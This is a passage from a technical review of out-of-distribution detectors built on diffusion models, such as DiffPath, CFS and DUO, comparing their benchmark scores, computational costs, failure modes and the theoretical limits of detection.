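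The effect on MSMA seems to be large. This version scored 0.438 and 0.490 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA with networks trained on CIFAR-10, while Heng and colleagues measured 1.000 for MSMA on the same pair, also with a model trained on CIFAR-10. Their own method, DiffPath, also starts from a noisy copy, and it reduces each noise estimate to a single number before computing its statistics. The table omits EigenScore and SCOPED because Rouzoumka and colleagues could not get suitable reruns of them.

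With a CelebA model, CFS barely outperforms the DiffPath results that Heng and colleagues published. Outside the strict protocol, CFS averaged 0.935 and DiffPath 0.931, though CFS needs only a tenth of the computation. With an ImageNet model the gap is wide, at 0.962 against 0.850. However, the 0.962 average includes a score of 0.994 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the pair on which resizing had raised DiffPath's score from 0.502 to 0.999, so it would be worth checking CFS for the same artefact.

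### What the path adds to a single reading

Comparing MSMA with DiffPath is the most direct test of whether following a path helps. Both use the network's noise estimate at ten levels, but only DiffPath connects the readings into a path. Connecting them did not improve detection, at least in these versions of the detectors, since MSMA has the higher average in all four columns of the table.

More steps don't help much either. On the discrete-step network trained on CIFAR-10, DiffPath averaged 0.802 with two evaluations, 0.766 with four and 0.779 with eight. CFS got worse when Rouzoumka and colleagues added noise levels, falling from 0.887 with one level to 0.868 with two and 0.843 with four. A reading under heavy noise scored 0.497, and averaging poor readings with a good one dilutes it. Their analysis supports using light noise because, for small b, the random variation that noise causes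 in an internal feature grows in proportion to b².

Some evidence does favor trajectories over single readings. With their ImageNet model, Heng and colleagues scored 0.856 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN using only the size of the noise estimates along the path, and 0.965 using only how the estimates change from step to step. Measuring that change takes at least two points, so a single output reading could not supply it. However, this is only one dataset pair, and the same statistic scored 0.394 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

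The cleanest test of whether to score a network's output or its internal activations uses U-ViT, a diffusion model built from transformer blocks instead of a U-Net. Rouzoumka and colleagues compared the two scores on the same model, at the same noise level and with one evaluation each. Detection averaged 0.778 with the pixel error of the output and 0.891 with a snapshot of a late block, while FPR95 fell from 65% to 21%. But the pixel error is a single number, while the snapshot has 1,024, each calibrated with its own mean and variance on in-distribution data. Part of the gain may therefore come from using more numbers rather than from where they are read. Splitting the output error into 1,024 separately calibrated parts would show how much.

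The experiments follow only output quantities along a path and read internal features only at separate noise levels, so they don't prove that paths are useless. The obvious untested combination is following internal features along a path.

### DUO: reconstruction error plus sensitivity

CFS uses the values of internal features, while DUO measures how strongly those features respond to small changes in the input. Javid and colleagues give an example in which only the response is informative. Familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where a feature φ is given by φ(x) = x. Unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly between 2 and 2.5, where φ(x) = 2(x − 2). In both cases φ's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a detector that uses only those values can do no better than chance. The slope of φ is 1 for familiar inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones, so it separates them perfectly.

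On images, DUO works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image, then move the noisy image a short distance forwards and backwards along each of 32 random directions.
2. Record how much one decoder layer changes along each direction, and stack the 32 responses as the rows of a matrix R.
3. Add up the three largest eigenvalues of RRᵀ, which measure the strongest responses. Do this at three noise levels and combine the results into a sensitivity score.
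4. Measure the pixel error after a single denoising step at five noise levels, and combine these into a reconstruction score.
5. Standardise both scores on 500 familiar images, and add them with weights γ for reconstruction and 1 − γ for sensitivity.

DUO chooses its settings using only familiar data, with rotated and upside-down copies of familiar images standing in for unfamiliar ones. It picks the decoder layer that best distinguishes the originals from these copies and uses the same copies to set γ. It uses the sensitivity at the noise levels where sensitivity varies least, relative to its average, among familiar images.

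The formula behind γ shows when adding a weak signal is worthwhile. Suppose that unfamiliar inputs raise the standardised reconstruction score by Δ_R and the sensitivity score by Δ_J on average, and that the two scores have correlation ρ on familiar data. The combined score then separates the averages by

d = (γΔ_R + (1 − γ)Δ_J) / √(γ² + (1 − γ)² + 2γ(1 − γ)ρ)

standard deviations. Take Δ_J = 2, Δ_R = −0.2 and ρ = −0.3, so that reconstruction error ranks inputs slightly the wrong way. Sensitivity alone gives d = 2. With γ = 0.2, d rises to 2.04, because the random variations of two negatively correlated scores partly cancel. Javid and colleagues measured correlations between −0.10 and −0.37 on their four familiar sets.

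On their benchmark, reconstruction alone averaged 0.704, sensitivity alone 0.856 and the combination 0.897. The table compares DUO with some competing methods over the 12 pairs and lists the time each takes to process one image on a data-centre GPU.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Forward evaluations | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | 0.897 | 197 | 0.28 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
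| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 350 | 3.62 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 10 | 0.29 |
| GEPC | 0.784 | 16 | 0.15 |
| LMD | 0.771 | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.584 | not given | not given |

DUO has or shares the highest score on eight of the 12 pairs. It falls furthest behind on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where it scored 0.544 and DiffPath 0.887. Sensitivity was at chance on this pair (0.501), while reconstruction error alone would have scored 0.697. DUO gave reconstruction error a weight of only 0.32 because it had been poor at recognising rotated CIFAR-100 images, which were a bad stand-in for faces. DiffPath also had an advantage because its network was trained on CelebA, while DUO's was trained only on CIFAR-100.

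Javid and colleagues also used some unfamiliar images to choose DUO's layer and noise levels, which raised the average to 0.920. They take this as a sign that better selection could improve the detector further. For three of the four models, though, these images came from CelebA. The whole gain came from the three pairs where CelebA is the unfamiliar set, and the average over the other nine pairs hardly changed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about detecting kinds of unfamiliar data that nobody has sampled.

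Measuring sensitivity at one noise level instead of three lowered their average only from 0.897 to 0.890. On the four pairs they examined in detail, the best internal layers separated familiar from unfamiliar images more widely than the network's output did. With SVHN as the unfamiliar set, sensitivity at the output barely shifted or shifted the wrong way. Rouzoumka and colleagues also conclude that the output is not the best place to measure.

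Neither paper tests the other's detector, but three dataset pairs allow a rough comparison because both groups used CIFAR-10 as the familiar set with an EDM network trained on it. DUO scored 0.986 against SVHN, 0.872 against CelebA and 0.876 against CIFAR-100. CFS scored 0.969, 0.468 and 0.665 on the same pairs. A layer's response may therefore carry information that its average values lack, as in the example with φ, although the two detectors also differ in their layers, noise levels and use of reconstruction error.

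DUO kept its lead on larger images. It scored 0.999 with faces of 256 by 256 pixels as the familiar set and animal faces as the unfamiliar one, while the next-best method, GEPC, scored 0.818. DUO averaged 0.882 against SVHN and Textures with a reduced ImageNet as the familiar set, compared with 0.732 for EigenScore. However, EigenScore did better than DUO on the scene photographs of LSUN and iSUN.

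### What the detectors cost

Reported forward evaluations range from one for CFS to 10,000 for LMD, but counts for the same method differ between papers. Javid and colleagues report 7,000 for EigenScore and 16 for GEPC, while Rouzoumka and colleagues report 300 and 8, respectively.

The number of evaluations also doesn't directly determine how long a detector takes. DUO's 197 evaluations cover 192 perturbed copies (two for each of 32 directions, at three noise levels) and five reconstructions. They are independent, so a GPU can process them together. As a result, DUO takes no longer on one image than DiffPath, whose ten steps must run in order. This helps a robot that must judge each camera frame as it arrives.

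The benefit should mostly disappear when there are many images to process, because the GPU is then busy anyway. Rouzoumka and colleagues timed their versions on a laptop GPU in batches of 128 images. DiffPath took 20 milliseconds per image, DDPM-OOD took 725 and CFS took 3. DiffPath and DDPM-OOD both took about 2 milliseconds per evaluation, and at that rate DUO would take about 20 times as long as DiffPath.

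The counts exclude training. DUO, EigenScore, DDPM-OOD and LMD need a diffusion model trained on the familiar data, while DiffPath and CFS can reuse an existing model. CFS did as well with 100 reference images as with the full reference set.

### Detectors built on labels or pretrained features

Most of these comparisons include only generative detectors. If the familiar images have labels, a developer can instead train a classifier and run a detector on its features. Heng and colleagues found that four such detectors beat DiffPath in their near-OOD test on CIFAR-10. They suggest that training on labels makes a network learn the fine details that distinguish classes, while a generative model only has to fit the data as a whole.

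DUO comes much closer, scoring 0.986 on SVHN and 0.876 on CIFAR-100, compared with the 0.990 and 0.894 that Dadalto and colleagues got by following an image through a classifier's layers. The papers used different protocols, so these small differences mean little. DUO needs no labels, but it requires a diffusion model and 197 evaluations per input, whereas the classifier runs once per input after training on fully labelled images. Where labels exist, these results give little reason to prefer DUO.

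CFS overlaps with both families because it uses a diffusion model as a source of features. Rouzoumka and colleagues tried replacing its simple score with the distance to the nearest reference images, a standard method for classifier features. This raised the average from 0.886 to 0.910 on the discrete-step network and from 0.916 to 0.950 on EDM. They kept the simpler score for their main results so that the comparison would test the features rather than the scoring rule.

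Encoders pretrained on other data are the least tested rival in these papers. Heng and colleagues credit Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021) with showing that the features of a single discriminative model can serve for OOD detection, but don't include that method in their comparison. On ImageNet, using a public diffusion model at 64 by 64 pixels, the decoder-only version of CFS averaged 0.701 over three unfamiliar sets and DiffPath averaged 0.580. On Textures alone, they scored 0.908 and 0.636 respectively. Ding and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour detector on a transformer's features, which averaged 0.925 with ImageNet as the familiar set and needed one pass through the encoder. This figure can't be compared directly with the others because the unfamiliar sets were different and the encoder was trained on far more than the familiar data. A fair test would run a pretrained encoder and a diffusion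 detector on the same images and report what data each was trained on.

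## Failures that trajectory detectors share with other deep detectors

Labels and pretrained encoders help with detection, but classifiers that use them still fail in many of the same situations as trajectory detectors. Better scores or tests can fix some of these failures, but others would remain whatever score a detector used.

### Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones

CIFAR-100 is hard for a CIFAR-10 model to detect as out-of-distribution because its photographs differ only in the objects they show. Javid and colleagues tested six diffusion detectors on this pair, on the pair with the roles swapped, and on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives their AUROCs.

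| Detector | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPath | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| GEPC | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| LMD | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.592 | 0.558 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.570 | 0.457 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.952 | 0.855 |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.899 | 0.755 |

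Four of the six methods are not far above chance at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. EigenScore and DUO do much better, and both measure how strongly the denoiser responds to small changes in its input. The difference between them is well within sampling error, since each test used only 500 images from each dataset.

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, no detector scores above 0.66 against CIFAR-10, and three rate the CIFAR-10 images as slightly more familiar than the CIFAR-100 images. A likely reason is that CIFAR-100 includes wolves, foxes, buses and pickup trucks, which resemble CIFAR-10's dogs and trucks. DiffPath's near-perfect scores on Tiny ImageNet look anomalous, and differences in resizing may explain them.

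Training with labels doesn't remove the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It reached 95% accuracy on those classes, but the Mahalanobis distance between features detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had not learned the features that distinguish cats from dogs, because telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require them.

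Li and colleagues also estimated how much error would remain whatever score a detector used. They trained a linear classifier on the features of labeled familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on new images. A real detector never has this information, so any remaining error suggests that the features don't separate the two kinds, though this isn't a strict limit because a nonlinear classifier might do better. On ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, a set of categories outside ImageNet's thousand, the error shrank slowly as networks and training sets grew. Even with features from the largest encoder, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95. More pretraining was still the best general remedy they found.

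Robot data have the same difficulty. In a small study, Javid and colleagues applied DUO to recordings of three simulated robots from D4RL, a public collection. DUO detected random movements with AUROCs of at least 0.997. But when the familiar recordings covered a controller from the start of training to a medium level of skill, and the unfamiliar ones came from a controller at that level, the AUROCs were 0.513, 0.579 and 0.516. With the roles swapped, they rose to 0.869, 0.991 and 0.940, presumably because the mixed recordings include clumsy early behaviour that the medium controller never shows.

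Here the unfamiliar data resemble part of the familiar data, which limits any detector. Suppose 20% of the familiar recordings look exactly like the unfamiliar ones. A detector that flags at most 5% of familiar recordings can then flag at most 25% of the unfamiliar ones, because it flags the matching familiar recordings at the same rate, and 25% of 20% is 5%. It isn't clear that this is a failure, since behaviour that is common in the familiar data is not really unfamiliar.

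### Differences that don't matter

A detector can also miss a clear shift in one feature because it combines that feature with many others that didn't shift. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on familiar images, and unfamiliar images shift just one of them, by 4 standard deviations. The square of that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.995. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squares of all 512 features, which averages 512 for familiar images and 528 for unfamiliar ones. Its standard deviation is about 32, so its AUROC is only 0.64.

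Li and colleagues measured this effect in four networks trained on ImageNet. They kept only the directions in feature space that best separated the familiar images from a given unfamiliar set, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. In one network, though, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A developer who has only familiar data can't tell which directions to keep.

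Generative models can also respond to irrelevant differences between images, such as changes in background or texture. Choi and colleagues designed their double projection to cancel changes in the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to their training images. They also showed that changes to the architecture can push a flow towards learning what the images depict.

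Differences in image processing are the easiest irrelevant differences to introduce by accident. The resizing artefact that Heng and colleagues found in their DiffPath results affected every test that paired small images (CIFAR or SVHN) with large ones (CelebA or Textures), because enlarging the small images blurred them, while shrinking the large ones did not.

The table shows DiffPath's AUROC before and after they gave both sets the same blur.

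| Familiar against unfamiliar | Resized differently | Resized alike |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 against Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| SVHN against Textures | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.856 | 0.856 |

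The first seven pairs mix small and large images, and all of them scored at least 0.998 before the correction. The last pair has small images on both sides, so the correction did not change its score. The apparent success on CIFAR-10 against CelebA came entirely from blur. On SVHN against CelebA, most of the score remained after the correction.

A developer can check for this kind of artefact by putting held-out familiar images through the same processing as the unfamiliar ones, for example by shrinking and re-enlarging them. If the detector flags the processed familiar images, the processing explains at least part of the result.

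When the inputs form a sequence, time can confound a detector's scores, as blur can. Mittag and colleagues introduced faults partway through simulated lunar landings and tested a detector that measures how quickly nearby paths in the data diverge. Its AUROC was 0.901 when they compared scores from after the fault with scores from before it. But scores also rose over time in fault-free landings, where the same comparison gave 0.812. When they compared each score with one from the same moment of a fault-free landing, the AUROC fell to 0.539. The scores had mostly reflected how far the landing had progressed. Any score computed over time needs this kind of time-matched control.

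### Tests that contain the wrong answers

Some apparent failures come from the test data. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023) addresses the presence of ImageNet objects in datasets that researchers use as out-of-distribution data for ImageNet. This matters for the autoencoder path score of Fumero and colleagues because two of their four out-of-distribution sets are collections of scene photographs. A photograph of an office or a street can easily contain a desk or a traffic light, and both are ImageNet classes.

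The effect on the metrics is easy to calculate. Suppose that a fraction c of the "unfamiliar" images are really familiar, and that the detector gives them the same scores as other familiar images. If its AUROC on the truly unfamiliar images is A, the measured value is

(1 − c) A + c/2.

With c = 0.2, a perfect detector scores 0.90, and its FPR95 is 19% instead of zero. A detector that scores well above 0.90 on such a set must be using something other than the objects, such as the style of the photographs. Contamination can therefore cause the wrong detector to rank above the right one. People can remedy this by checking the unfamiliar images one by one.

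Pretraining creates a different overlap, because the internet images used to train an encoder may include the "unfamiliar" test set, or many images like it. Li and colleagues report that such pretraining improves detection, but they don't measure how much of the improvement comes from this overlap. Whether the overlap helps or hurts should also depend on the detector. An encoder that has learned to recognise the unfamiliar objects may separate them better from the familiar ones. A diffusion model trained on those objects will reconstruct them well, so a detector based on reconstruction error will score them as more familiar.

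Graber and colleagues avoided the problem for proteins by removing whole protein families from the training data. For a large public model, a developer can at least use test images newer than the model.

A benchmark can also mislead by covering too few kinds of data. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) argue that detectors perform inconsistently across datasets. In the results of Javid and colleagues, for example, DiffPath has the lowest score of the six detectors on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and the highest on CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet. In the lunar landings, Mittag and colleagues found that three detectors split first place across nine kinds of fault.

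Combining scores improves detection only in some cases. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to a classifier's confidence score, which improved detection of Textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. An average over many datasets hides such differences, so a detector's results on the kind of shift likely to occur in its intended use are more useful.

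### Inputs designed to fool the detector

The inputs in the results above were not chosen to defeat the detector. An attacker can search for small changes that lower an input's score enough for the detector to accept it. The effects of random changes to the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose changes that all lower the score. If the score depends equally and linearly on every value, these changes have about 55 times the effect of random ones of the same size.

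Input changes that are hard to see can take a detector's performance from excellent to far worse than chance. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) compares a range of detectors and concludes that a detector is highly unlikely to withstand small perturbations unless it was trained against them. In Mirzaei and Mathis's comparison, the average AUROC of CATEX, which had no such training, fell almost to zero.

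Adversarial training is the best available defense against adversarial attacks. With it, Mirzaei and Mathis's stability-trained embeddings lost much less performance under attack, though they scored lower than CATEX on ordinary images.

Salehi and colleagues list adversarial robustness among the basic requirements for future detectors, but neither Heng and colleagues nor Javid and colleagues report testing for it. Both detectors add noise or follow a path through a network many times. This might make an attack harder, but it isn't evidence that the detectors would resist one.

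### No score works against every alternative

Even a detector that uses the exact distribution of the familiar data fails on some unfamiliar data. Suppose familiar inputs are rolls of a fair die and unfamiliar inputs are rolls of a die that always lands on six. Every roll has the same probability under the fair die, so every roll gets the same likelihood score, and the AUROC is 0.5. A score equal to the number rolled has an AUROC of 0.92 against this loaded die, but only 0.08 against a die that always lands on one.

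*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for any score computed from a single input, some unfamiliar distribution exists on which the detector does no better than chance. The theorem requires that different inputs can share the same score, as they always do when a detector reduces 3,072 colour values to one number. The proof constructs an unfamiliar distribution whose scores are distributed as in the familiar one, but with a different mix of inputs at each score. The result applies to likelihood, reconstruction error and every trajectory score, since each reduces the input to a single number.

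When the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, every detector makes some errors, even one built with exact knowledge of both. For example, a fair die sometimes lands on six, and no detector can distinguish that roll from a six rolled with a loaded die.

The theorem shows only that undetectable distributions exist, and these may be mixtures that no camera would produce. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath therefore recommend stating which unfamiliar distributions matter before comparing detectors. One score can be called better than another only with respect to those distributions.

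Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study the problem using PAC learning, the theory of when enough training data leads to a nearly optimal result. They derive a condition that any learnable version of the task must satisfy, and use it to prove that learning is impossible in some scenarios. The dice example helps show why this can happen. The best rule depends on whether the unfamiliar die will favour six or one, but rolls of the fair die look the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't learn from them which rule to use, however many it sees.

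Fang and colleagues also note that the conditions behind these theorems may not hold in practice, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical settings. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) weaken the requirement from uniform learnability, where one sample size must be enough for every permitted distribution, to non-uniform learnability, where the sample size can depend on the distribution. Several negative results then become positive, and they provide algorithms for all the learnable cases.

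For example, suppose that familiar inputs fill a number of separate intervals on a line and unfamiliar inputs fall in the gaps. For any given number of intervals, some sample size is enough, but more intervals require more samples, so no single size is enough for every number. A developer who doesn't know how finely the familiar data are divided therefore can't tell whether a given training set is large enough.

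### Whether detectors measure the right quantity

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that common detectors do not measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature distances measure how unusual the network's representation of the input is, and confidence scores measure how uncertain the predicted label is.

ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes are familiar by definition, but a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give them. Confidence scores separated these photographs from the unfamiliar images of ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Detectors that rely on confidence can also mistake unfamiliar images for familiar ones, such as the "striped" images in Textures, which classifiers label about as confidently as familiar photographs. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, confidence-based detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar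 images on average when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

One of their language examples is weaker. They trained a model on MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and counted it as a failure that detectors accepted over 95% of the examples in another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels, so a good model should perhaps accept its examples.

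Density also differs from the quantity a detector needs, even without the likelihood reversals seen with images. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data follow a standard Gaussian and unfamiliar data follow the same Gaussian shifted to a mean of 2. With the correct density, the detector flags values far from zero in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, flags large values instead and reaches 0.921, the best possible AUROC. But if the unfamiliar data are centred at −2, the correct model still scores 0.855 and the wrong one scores 0.079. A more accurate density can therefore make a worse detector for some kinds of unfamiliar data.

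The criticism also applies to trajectory detectors. In DiffPath, a low density of path statistics means that an image's path is unusual, but a rare familiar image can have an unusual path, and an unfamiliar image can have a typical one. Li and colleagues don't test DiffPath or the other path scores, but they report that the training loss of a diffusion transformer can fail badly as a detection score.

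They also examine several popular remedies:

- **Training on outliers.** They trained a classifier to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most of the sets with new categories, but not on MNIST. It also lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects that looked different, for example because of noise.
- **An extra class for unfamiliar inputs.** They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like anything in the extra class.
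- **Disagreement between plausible models.** More familiar data leave fewer plausible models, so disagreement shrinks even though unfamiliar inputs are as common as before. In their test with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew.

What they recommend instead is to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. If a fraction π of inputs are unfamiliar, with density q, and the rest have density p, then the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are

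π/(1 − π) × q(x)/p(x).

Familiar data give information only about p. The other two quantities require examples of unfamiliar inputs or assumptions about them, which again raises the problem Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath describe. Li and colleagues are right that a feature distance or a density is not this probability, but nobody can calculate it from familiar data alone, so some stand-in is unavoidable. In practice, the stand-in has to work for the unfamiliar inputs that are likely to occur.

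They also advise developers to decide first whether they want to detect a shift at all. A hospital that buys a new scanner may be better off with a model that still reads its images correctly than with one that flags every image.

### Why a threshold limits false alarms but not misses

A deployed detector needs a threshold as well as a score, and familiar data are enough to set one that controls false alarms. If the threshold is the k-th highest score among n held-out familiar inputs, a new familiar input reaches it with probability k/(n + 1), barring ties. With n = 999 and k = 50, that is 5%. This holds for any score, however poor, as long as new familiar inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, a condition that a change of camera can break.

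There is no similar guarantee for misses, because the share of unfamiliar inputs that fall below the threshold depends on their scores, and the developer has none of those inputs. Suppose unfamiliar inputs are rare, making up 100 of 100,000 inputs, and detection scores follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, centered at 0 for familiar inputs and at 3 for unfamiliar ones. The AUROC is then 0.983, which would be the top result on many benchmarks.

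| Familiar inputs flagged | False alarms | Unfamiliar inputs caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 91 of 100 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 75 of 100 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 46 of 100 | 32% |

A stricter threshold makes alarms more credible, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% the detector misses more than half of the unfamiliar inputs. Setting that threshold also takes thousands of held-out familiar inputs, since on average only 0.5 out of 500 would exceed it.

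An operator can't detect the misses from the number of alarms either. At 5%, this detector raises about 5,086 alarms, while one that assigns scores at random raises about 5,000 and catches only 5 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs. The count varies by about 70 either way by chance, so the totals alone can't reliably distinguish the two detectors.

The problem is worse for near-OOD inputs. If scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 followed two Gaussians of equal width, DUO, with an AUROC of 0.876, would catch about half of the CIFAR-100 images at a 5% false alarm rate and about 7% at a 0.1% rate. DiffPath, with an AUROC of 0.554, would catch about 7% at a 5% false alarm rate, barely more than the 5% that random flagging would catch.

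Mittag and colleagues saw the effect of a strict threshold in their lunar landing experiments. The detector with the best overall AUROC (0.874) predicts the lander's next state and scores the error. It raised an alarm only when this score exceeded the highest score on held-out familiar data. The alarm came an average of 272 steps after a fault began, counting missed faults as 334 steps. For a fault that changed the lander's dynamics, the detector had an AUROC of 0.927 but an average delay of 297 steps. On the same fault, a detector based on statistics of short stretches of the flight had a slightly lower AUROC (0.899) and an average delay of 27 steps.

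If unfamiliar inputs tend to arrive together, as they do after a sensor breaks, a detector can pool their scores. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues does this for batches of images. Pooling doesn't help with a single unfamiliar input among thousands of ordinary ones. A developer can measure the miss rate for such isolated inputs only by collecting real examples, and the result applies only to similar inputs.
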